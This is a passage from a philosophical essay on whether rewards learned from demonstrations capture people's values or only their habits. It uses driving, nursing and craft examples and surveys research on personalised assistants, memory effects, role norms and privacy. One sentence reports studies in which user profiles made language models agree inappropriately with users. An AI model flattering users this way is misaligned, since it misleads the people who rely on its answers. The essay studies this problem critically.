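In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised economists for using one preference ordering to represent four things: a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done, and their actual choices. A person described this way might choose consistently, but Sen thought that they must be "a bit of a fool" if they had no use for the distinctions between the four. A reward fitted to demonstrations is designed to describe a person's choices. Treating it as a list of their values assumes that it also describes their idea of what should be done.

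Suppose an impatient driver can follow the car ahead at a gap of 1 second, with a reward of 4 units, or 3 seconds, with a reward of 0. The driver chooses the 1-second gap on 98 per cent of drives. The car also has a setting that enforces the 3-second gap, which the driver can switch on before leaving home but can't switch off on the road. Under the fitted reward, a drive is worth about 4 units with the setting off and 0 with it on, so the softmax rule predicts that the driver will switch it on about 2 per cent of the time. But the driver switches it on 88 per cent of the time. An engineer can make the model fit by adding a reward of 6 units for switching the setting on, but the model then describes someone who likes both following closely and switching on the setting that prevents it. A more natural explanation is that the driver disapproves of the desire to follow closely but usually acts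 on it once on the road.

This example also limits what Sen's criticism shows, because pressing the button is a choice too, so choices can be evidence about what people think they should do. The mistake is assuming that all of a person's choices are evidence of the same thing.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which appears in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), describes the driver's attitude precisely. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drive close. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, and struggles against the craving without success. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would revive it if it faded.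 The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should win. A log of when each addict takes the drug could be the same for all three, although only the willing addict wants to be moved by the craving.

Frankfurt allows that adults can be wantons in some respects. If A has never cared whether A acts on the desire for a short gap, A is a wanton about gaps. The style then fails Frankfurt's test even though A has never rejected it.

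Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires, and asks why they should have special authority when a person might not care about them either. Frankfurt had replied that once somebody commits decisively to a desire, no further question arises, but Watson finds this arbitrary. In Watson's view, people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Driver B may think it worthwhile to leave room for others to merge without having considered B's own desires. For Watson, that judgement is enough, and B may then also want to be moved by it.

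In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999), David Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account, A values short gaps if A wants to want them. Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts is awkward for this definition. The doctor might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients, without wanting to take the drug or thinking it good. The obvious fix is to count only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. By that standard, A's style is not among A's values if A would be just as happy to like longer gaps.

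All these philosophers hold that someone can act on a desire without valuing its object. A style may fail all their tests if the person has never thought about it, wouldn't defend it and has no wish to keep liking it. So we can't infer that a person values something just because they always do it, though this leaves open how many real styles would fail the tests.

### Endorsement that comes only when someone asks

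People rarely think about how they drive or cook, so requiring them to have already approved of their style would be too demanding. Endorsement, which means approving of one's own preference or habit on reflection, can exist as a disposition before anyone asks about it. Lewis's definition refers to what people would be disposed to value, and Frankfurt stresses that people can act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought. For example, some people who want to be kind are naturally moved by kindness.

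*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* gives even less importance to what people say. It describes valuing one's marriage as fundamentally a way of living, which includes spending time working through tensions, being willing to compromise one's career, and becoming alarmed if one's spouse seems to be losing interest. Saying that one values the marriage is only part of this pattern. By this account, someone who has never described their style as worthwhile may still value it, but their behavior in the task alone is not enough evidence. If A valued short gaps, one would expect A to resist a car that prevents them, and perhaps to be pleased when a child learns to drive the same way.

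Asking people whether they endorse a style may itself lead them to endorse it. Someone who has never thought about their pace at work may defend it only because they were asked. Watson also warns that a desire can influence a person's judgement, so that they call something worthwhile only while they want it. An interviewer can reduce these problems by asking on several days, away from the task, and after the person has spent some time doing the task differently. The interviewer should also mention what the person gives up by keeping the style, since approval of a habit that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that someone would give up anything for it.

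The person must also know which style they are endorsing. In Basu and colleagues' experiment, many students failed to pick out their own driving, so a student could sincerely approve of "the way I drive" while imagining a different style. Showing people unlabelled examples before asking whether they approve would separate approval of the style from approval of themselves.

Some philosophers might object to leaving a style out of a person's values just because it fails the test of endorsement, since an unreflective style can be part of who someone is. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes research on how people judge the "true self" of a character called Sandra. When Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't, many people say that the craving is not part of her true self. When she feels an aversion to heroin but wishes she could use it to fit in with friends,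 people tend to say that the aversion is part of her true self. Knobe adds a third case to remove the influence of whether the desires are good or bad. Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another, and most people attribute the unreflective desire to her true self more than the reflective one.

Knobe's examples seriously challenge the idea that people ordinarily identify a person's true self with what the person endorses, but they are weaker evidence about values. Lifelong shyness may be part of who someone is, and their friends may be fond of it, while the person sees no worth in it. An unreflective style can therefore be important to someone's identity without being one of their values, and anyone who wants to preserve it needs a reason other than the person's own approval.

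### A cook, a nurse, a driver and a craftsman

A cook always works slowly and has never thought about it. For now, this pace fails Frankfurt's and Watson's tests. It also expresses no ideal that the cook knows of, though Stoner didn't know of his either. A month in a faster kitchen would help show whether the cook values working slowly. If the cook soon stops noticing the difference, the slow pace was probably just a habit. If the cook is uncomfortable for two weeks and then content, the discomfort was like the smoker's. But if the cook still thinks after a month that the work has lost something worthwhile, such as the chance to pay attention to the food, then working slowly passes Watson's test. If the cook misses only the better sauces, a quicker method that made equally good ones would be no loss.

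A nurse with a gentle manner spends 12 minutes on each patient, while colleagues spend 8. The nurse thinks frightened people deserve the extra time, wants to be moved by that thought and aspires to be a kind nurse, so the manner passes all the tests. But the nurse mainly values the patients' comfort. If the record contains only treatments and times, a reward fitted to it may represent the nurse, like the cook, as liking slow work. A machine that learned from that reward could spend 12 minutes on each patient without being gentle.

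How much the manner should count is a separate question from whether the nurse endorses it. It adds 40 minutes to a round of ten patients, and the nurse may agree that speed matters more when somebody is in danger. The nurse may also stay late without pay to finish. In Sen's terms, that choice is a better guide to what the nurse thinks should be done than to the nurse's welfare.

The driver who dislikes their own impatience resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The impatience expresses the driver's personality, so it fits Robinson's account, but the driver doesn't aspire to it, judge it good or want to have the desires that come with it. The driver may still value arriving early. Someone who asks only "Do you approve of how you drive?" would miss this, because the driver would say no on account of the irritation, not the wish to get home.

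The case looks easy partly because most people think impatience is bad. Following Knobe, one can reverse it by imagining a naturally patient driver who wishes to be pushier because friends make fun of the long gaps the driver leaves. Frankfurt's test treats both drivers alike, since each wants to act on a different desire. Watson's test can distinguish them, because the patient driver wants to please friends but may still judge on reflection that leaving room is the better way to drive.

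A craftsman rounds every table edge, following the house style he learned as an apprentice in a workshop. Philosophers of art would call this a general style, which *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) describes as a set of distinctive properties that sets works in the style apart from others. Wollheim distinguished general styles, including the style of a school, from an artist's individual style (*Artistic style*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Since everyone in the workshop rounds edges, doing so is a local custom and not the craftsman's personal style.

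The craftsman can value the house style even if training instilled it. Watson describes people whose upbringing alone makes them feel they mustn't divorce or move away from their families, and who see no justification for the feeling. Such desires aren't values, because the person's present judgement doesn't support them. If the craftsman now judges that rounded edges are more comfortable and last longer, the style counts as a value on Watson's account. But training can shape judgement too. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises this problem for Frankfurt by asking about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to want the lives they have. Watson adds that the problem applies equally to *Free Agency*.

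Everyone's tastes have influences, so no test can reveal what the craftsman would have liked without them. A practical test is whether the craftsman still approves of rounded edges after getting to know the alternatives well. The craftsman could spend a year making square-edged tables for another workshop and then choose freely. A return to rounded edges might still come from habit or skill, but the craftsman's reasons would now be based on a comparison.

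### When a difference is moral

Suppose someone gives 20 per cent of their income to people in need, while friends with similar incomes give 2 per cent. A method that separates altruism from a person's other rewards, like Villin and Dimitrakakis's, might assign this person a higher altruism level than their friends. That would measure the difference, but not show whether it is a matter of style. The difference is a matter of style only if giving 2 per cent is also an acceptable way to treat strangers in need, and people disagree about that.

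The motive matters too. One donor may give because other people's relief makes them happy, which Sen calls sympathy. Another may give because they think they ought to, even though it leaves them worse off, which Sen calls commitment. If other people's relief no longer made the first donor happy, they might stop giving without thinking they had done anything wrong, while the second donor would think they had let someone down by stopping.

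Smith (1989) suggests a way to distinguish moral differences from others. People who care about morality disapprove of those who ignore it, meaning that they think those people are making a mistake. People who care about etiquette may say they disapprove of those who ignore it, but Smith thinks they mostly just avoid such people as "not one of us". By this test, generosity is a moral matter to the donor if the donor thinks the friends are wrong to give so little. It is closer to a style if the donor sees giving as one good way to spend money and the friends' theatre tickets as another.

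The test shows how people regard a difference, and they can be wrong. Teachers once punished children for writing with their left hands, which was never a moral failing. Similarly, the friends don't disapprove of each other, but that is poor evidence that 2 per cent is enough.

Smith offers the principle that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least when nothing outweighs it. If the principle is valid, someone who sees no reason to help is making a mistake in reasoning, unlike someone who dislikes strawberry. Smith leaves open whether any such principle is valid. Even if this one is, it doesn't determine how much of their income a person should give away.

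Lewis and some utilitarians would disagree about that. According to Nolan, Lewis thought ordinary morality is right to let people decline to make great sacrifices for distant strangers, while a strict utilitarian might require them to give away nearly everything beyond what they need to live on. If Lewis is right, the donor may be giving more than morality requires, and giving less can be permissible. If the utilitarian is right, both the donor and the friends give too little, and the difference between them is a moral one.

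Part of the difference can be stylistic on either view. Nolan suggests that the director of a food relief programme and an artist who makes uplifting work might want to spend their days differently without either being morally better. Two people who give the same amount might also prefer different causes or ways of helping. But an observer needs a moral view to decide which of their differences are morally optional, and cannot get one from a record of who gave how much.

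## For which purposes a learned reward should include style

Whether a learned reward should include a person's style depends on what the reward is for, and a style can belong in it even if it is not among the person's values. A reward used to forecast traffic should include driver A's 1-second gap whether or not A approves of it, but a machine that drives A to work might do better without it.

### Predicting a person

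Suppose a car in the next lane wants to merge in front of A and needs a gap of at least 2 seconds. If the task reward is the average of A's and B's rewards, it is the same for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, so a forecast based on it gives a two-thirds chance that A will leave enough room. But A does so on only 13 per cent of drives. A good forecast also has to include A's habits and regular mistakes, because they affect what A does as much as A's tastes do.

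Sometimes, though, style adds very little to a forecast. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving recordings from 465 people and trained programs to predict a car's movements over the next few seconds from the previous 5 seconds. Also giving the programs 5 minutes of the same driver's other driving reduced the error in predictions 5 seconds ahead by only 0.8 per cent. A likely reason is that the previous 5 seconds already show how closely the driver is following the car in front. Someone forecasting next week's traffic doesn't have that recent evidence, so style could matter more for their forecast.

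### Acting in someone's name

An assistant that answers messages as a particular person needs some of that person's style, because readers will take the words as the person's own. If the replies are bland, colleagues may think the person has become distant.

Copying a person's usual style can make a message worse. Suppose a manager whose recorded messages are all two lines long has an assistant reply to a colleague whose father has just died. A two-line reply would seem cold, and the manager would probably have written more. The reward should therefore represent how the manager's style changes with the occasion, but the record may contain no condolence messages to learn this from. The manager may also dislike some of their own habits, as several employees did in Shang and colleagues' study.

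Opinions need different treatment from tone. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) distinguishes affective alignment (tone, empathy and rapport) from epistemic alignment (whether a chatbot adopts the user's beliefs), and argues that personalisation should ideally change only affective alignment. That is good advice for a chatbot that answers a user's questions. But if the manager asks for a letter to a newspaper, the assistant has to argue for the manager's opinion, because the letter is supposed to express it.

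### Doing a task for someone

When a machine does a task for someone, style matters mainly where it affects what the person receives. For example, a kitchen robot needs to learn how spicy its owner likes curry, but copying the owner's slow onion chopping would only delay dinner.

A more serious problem arises when a style from one activity affects another. Many assistants store notes about the user, called memories, and add them to later requests. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether notes about someone's private life would change how an assistant did professional work. In one of their 105 scenarios, the user likes to skim novels, and the assistant has to check a large product catalogue before merging it with another. The assistant can choose a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check, and the user's habit of skimming novels shouldn't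 influence that choice.

For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues counted how many of the important settings changed for the worse compared with a run without memories. The average share for each of the eight models was between 5 and 12 per cent with neutral memories, and between 38 and 83 per cent with memories of traits such as impatience or thrift. These figures are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. When they moved the memories to other scenarios with no wording in common, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for GPT-5.4.

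A user's beliefs can also affect answers that should not depend on them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that adding a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement with the user by 6.97 percentage points. An assistant can explain a medicine in the user's preferred style without agreeing with the user about whether it works.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

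In his Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways to understand a machine that "learns what I want". Ambitious value learning tries to learn what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person dies. Narrow value learning tries to learn the aims behind what the person is doing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A narrow learner may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue short-term goals very different from the person's own.

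Style fits easily into narrow learning because it is part of how someone wants a particular task done. The rule about recognisable errors also suggests a test for doubtful habits. A narrow learner could lengthen A's 1-second gap if A saw how far a car travels before it stops and agreed that the gap was too short. If A understood the risk and still wanted 1 second, the learner could not treat the gap as an error, although other people might object to it.

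In ambitious learning, the reward should include a style only if the style is part of what A wants overall, which in most cases would require A to endorse it. Something A wants more might still override an endorsed style. If A's main long-term wish were to live to see grandchildren, an ambitious learner might keep A off the road.

Christiano accepts that narrow learning may not be enough for machines that can make much better long-term plans than people. He defends it by arguing that people's nearer aims include staying in control of their machines and understanding better what they want. A machine that helped with those aims would help people work out their long-term values themselves. This argument also favours keeping style for now. A narrow learner can follow the gap A prefers now and adjust if A's taste changes, whereas an ambitious learner that discards the gap as a habit has to be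 right about A from the start.

### One system for many people

A minibus that carries both A and B can leave only one gap at a time. If its designers leave style out, they may have no basis for choosing between gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. If they include style by pooling everyone's demonstrations, the minibus can end up with a driving style that few of its passengers prefer. In Chang and colleagues' lane experiment, the imitating policy spent 36 per cent of its time in a lane that only one of the three agents preferred, and the pooled policy spent 38 per cent of its time there.

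*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that designers start from the norms of a system's role instead of individual preferences. It argues that preferences change over time, depend on context and on other people, and can adapt to bad circumstances, so there may be no single set of preferences for a system to satisfy. A reward learned in one context usually represents what makes something good of its kind, such as a good summary, rather than what is good for the person overall.

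Tan and colleagues add that developers already train systems for roles, even when they describe the work as learning preferences. Annotators who judge which of two answers is more helpful are applying a standard, and may not choose the answer they would enjoy more. For a general-purpose assistant, Tan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain about what a user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind their requests, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

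The norm for the minibus might be a gap of at least 2 seconds, regardless of how the passengers drive their own cars. But role norms don't always exclude style. A good secretary learns how an employer likes letters to sound, and Tan and colleagues say that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help.

A critic could reply that role norms can reflect the majority's style, just as a pooled reward can. If the people who define a good assistant like brief answers, "gets to the point" may become part of the role, and users who find brevity rude will have to ask for longer answers. The people whose style becomes the norm may not be a majority. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report in *Personalisation within bounds* that five contractors supplied half of the feedback for one language model, and that about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent for another.

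Tan and colleagues anticipate much of this reply. They warn that if most annotators overlook some forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm, and they suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most. They also want the people affected to negotiate the norms. Passengers can challenge a published rule about gaps more easily than a weight inside a pooled reward. But where negotiation is impractical, Tan and colleagues would let systems follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Whoever predicts that agreement may mistake local customs for common sense.

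The reply is therefore a reason to keep role norms to a minimum more than to abandon them. The minibus needs some rule about gaps, and copying what most demonstrators do is no more neutral than following a rule that people have discussed. Where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, Tan and colleagues see no great loss in each person having their own system with their own goals.

### Representing people in a collective decision

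Suppose a town is considering a ban on gaps under 2 seconds, and an official estimates its effects from A's and B's fitted rewards. Under the softmax model, with passing reasons counted as part of what each driver wants, the average value of a drive falls from 4.14 to 2.13 units for A and from 4.14 to 4.13 for B. If the official leaves out style and uses only the average task reward, the estimated loss is the same for both drivers, and the official misses that A would lose much more than B.

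If the official keeps style and adds up the losses, the ban looks like a bad idea, but this calculation leaves out the people in front of A and assumes that A's unit is worth as much as B's. It also treats A's driving as a vote against the ban, although A might support it. Someone can follow closely every morning and still want a rule that stops everyone from doing so, particularly if they also dislike being followed closely.

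Tan and colleagues say that preferences collected from people are information about what matters, not the goal itself. In the town's case, the official could use the estimates to show who would have to change their driving, then ask residents what they think of the ban. The same approach works for styles that people value. If a hospital plans to limit visits to 8 minutes per patient, the gentle nurse could explain to the committee what the extra 4 minutes are for.

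### Data, habits and privacy

Personalisation has clear benefits, such as fewer attempts to get a useful answer, more control for users, and better service for people who speak a dialect or have a disability (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*). For the user, the main drawbacks are the data it requires, the habits it may preserve, and the loss of privacy.

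The need for data is a weaker objection for some styles than for others. A few drives are enough to tell A from B, but not to estimate 22 separate weights. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people whose preferences differ most from the defaults have to correct the system most often. Developers can reduce this effort by using data from similar users, but if "similar" means the same age or district, the system infers someone's tastes from a category they may not have chosen.

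A system can also preserve a habit the person wants to change. Suppose A becomes a parent and wants B's longer gaps from then on. After 1,000 old drives and 100 new ones, the average gap in A's log is only 1.30 seconds, so a reward fitted to the whole log still describes someone who likes to follow closely. If a car that copies A's old style had done those 100 new drives, the log would show no change. In their earlier paper, Kirk and colleagues describe this risk as users becoming more like their past selves. They compare the cause to the "missing ratings" problem in recommender systems, where people can rate only what the system has shown them.

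Giving less weight to old drives would help. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve the same user over a long period, describes a user who stops eating pork and takes up Cantonese food. A memory that crossed out old preferences served this user better than one that searched past records. But the search did worse mainly because it failed to find preferences that were in the records, so this is only weak evidence for crossing out old ones.

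Leaving style out can also influence people. Kirk and colleagues warn that users may drift towards a technology's defaults. If every car left a 2-second gap, A and B might both get used to it. A driver who dislikes their own impatience might welcome that change, but it would be a loss for someone who values their style.

Good evidence supports the privacy objection. Wang and colleagues tested how well programs could recognise drivers who were not in the training data, using 5 minutes of each person's driving. The best program ranked another drive by the same person above a drive by somebody else 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On pairs of one-minute recordings matched for car model, traffic situation, speed and following distance, it was right 81 per cent of the time. A program that used only video scored 93.7 per cent on the first test but 67.5 per cent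 on the matched pairs, probably because it had mostly recognised places. Video can therefore identify people by the places they visit, even if it captures little of their driving style.

When Wang and colleagues gave their best representation for recognising drivers to a program that predicted the drivers' movements, the predictions became slightly worse. A company therefore can't assume that it needs a profile that identifies each driver to make good forecasts. A single weight for gap length also reveals much less about a driver than the log it was learned from, since thousands of drivers may have the same weight.

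Other uses of the data can harm people even if the identification is correct. According to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), sudden braking may reflect someone's driving style or a proper response to danger, and data from the car's internal network alone cannot show which. An insurer that treated it as style might charge a careful driver more for braking to avoid a child. According to the same paper, many carmakers collect far more personal data than its study did. Removing style from a reward gives drivers little protection if the company keeps the recordings.

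### Costs to other people

A's preference for a short gap affects the driver ahead, who never agreed to it. Suppose that, compared with a 2-second gap, a 1-second gap makes A 2 units better off and the driver ahead 3 units worse off on the same scale. A machine that maximises A's reward will leave a 1-second gap, making the two drivers 1 unit worse off in total. More data from A wouldn't correct this, because A's reward includes the other driver's loss only so far as A cares about it.

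Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits on personalised language models. Laws rule out some uses for everyone, each company adds its own restrictions, and users decide the rest. They suggest that users might have complete freedom over things like the style and reading level of a chatbot's answers, which create few risks for others. That is reasonable for answers that only the user reads. A curt email also affects its recipient, but the harm is usually small.

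Following distance needs tighter limits than tone. The law might forbid tailgating, the manufacturer might set a minimum gap of 2 seconds, and the owner could choose any gap of at least that length. A's car would then leave 2 seconds and B's would leave 3, so their styles would still differ, but A could no longer impose a 1-second gap on anyone. This loss to A is acceptable if the limit prevents enough harm to others, which the manufacturer has to establish from crash data, not from what most drivers prefer.

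### Ways to use style more safely

Storing the task reward and the personal reward separately lets an engineer use the same records for several purposes. Chang and colleagues first train a policy on the shared reward, then adapt it to a new preference while penalising departures from the shared policy. For a single choice, this makes the probability of each option proportional to

p × exp(personal reward ÷ β)

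where p is the option's probability under the shared policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the shared policy leaves the three gaps equally often and A's personal rewards for them are 2, 0 and −2. With β = 1, the adapted policy leaves 1 second on 87 per cent of drives, as A does. With β = 4, it does so on 51 per cent, and with a very large β it ignores A's style. An engineer could use β = 1 to predict A and a very large β for the minibus.

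Storing the personal reward separately does not determine what belongs to the task or guarantee safety. With a moderate β, a large enough personal reward for tailgating would still outweigh the penalty. A hard limit, such as the 2-second minimum, prevents tailgating however strong the preference is. The two remedies work well together because the limit protects other people, and the personal reward determines which of the permitted behaviors is selected.

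Neither remedy prevents a style from affecting the wrong task, such as a taste for skimming novels affecting a catalogue check. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, which reduced the share of worsened settings from 50 to 33 per cent, compared with 7 per cent with neutral memories. They also tried a filter that removes irrelevant memories before the model sees them. It removed every misleading memory in their own scenarios, but in harder cases it kept 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the filter had to infer that a follower of Peter Singer's ethics probably wants vegetarian meals.

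In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this more finely. It compares each memory with the current request and weakens the parts of the memory that don't suit the request. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the share of tests in which a memory from one area of life affected an unrelated task fell from 27.0 to 3.5 per cent. The assistant's score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the improvement did not come from discarding useful memories.

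A machine can also stay uncertain about what someone wants and ask when the answer matters. Suppose a car assigns equal probability to a new passenger having A's rewards or B's. Any gap it chooses will earn 2 units on average, while asking first and complying will earn 4, so asking adds 2 units. Once the car is 98 per cent sure, acting without asking earns 3.92 units on average, and asking adds only 0.08. The car should therefore ask a new passenger once, and ask again only if the passenger starts to correct it.

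Current assistants could ask more often. Dabas and colleagues found that when models were free to reply in conversation, they usually went ahead with the task without asking for clarification. Asking has limits, though, because people often misjudge their own style. A's answer also can't settle what the driver ahead should have to accept, so the minimum gap has to apply whatever A says. Telling people that a system is using their profile is not enough either. In the investment study by Rahman and colleagues, personalised arguments changed participants' rankings even though they said they felt more influenced.
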